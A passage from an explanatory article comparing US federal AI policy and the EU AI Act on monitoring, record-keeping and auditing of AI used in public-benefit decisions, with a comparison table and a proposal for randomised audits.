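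The monitoring rule requires testing and periodic human review "where feasible". It sets no sample size and does not require a comparison group, so an agency might comply by having staff read a few files they choose each month. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations, but the agency must publish a summary of the reasons.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the systems. The news site FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done. Several, including the Department of Veterans Affairs, had met the requirements, and a few seemed to have missed the deadline. Others had decided that their systems were not high-impact after all. The Department of Energy relabelled two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which FedScoop notes exempted them from the rules. That may be fair for an office assistant, but the label is harder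 to judge elsewhere. The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses, and its inspector general called for better classification in September, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) describes advice from the government's personnel agency that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category. Agencies could settle some of these disputes by measuring how often officials change their decisions after seeing the software's advice. If officials changed 12.5% of their decisions, as in the imagined agency, it would be hard to argue that the software only supports officials.

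In the European Union, the corresponding duties have not started. The European Commission's *Article 26*, which reproduces that part of the AI Act, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign competent people to oversee them, monitor them according to the provider's instructions, report serious incidents, and tell people that they are subject to such a system. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, as must insurers that use AI to price health and life cover, according to VDE, a German engineering association. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set 2 December 2027 as the starting date for uses such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

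| | EU AI Act | US federal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Start date for benefit decisions | 2 December 2027 | 3 April 2026 |
| Monitoring | According to the provider's instructions | Testing and periodic human review, where feasible |
| Comparison with decisions made without AI | No duty in Article 26 | Expected benefit only, before use |
| Records | Logs for at least six months | Documentation, with no set period |
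| Random audit of decisions | No duty in Article 26 | No duty in the minimum practices |

The imagined agency would need to keep its logs for longer than the six-month minimum. It has to wait for the appeal deadline before it draws the audit sample, and deaths and earnings take a year or more to appear in the records. If it deleted the logs after six months, it could no longer tell which claimants had an official who saw the advice. The Act requires a retention period appropriate to the system's purpose, so the agency could justify keeping the logs longer, subject to data protection law.

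OMB's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules people have written, so its policy would not cover a calculation like Robodebt's income averaging, however many people it affected. An agency could still evaluate such software the same way, by withholding its result from officials in a random share of cases and auditing their decisions.
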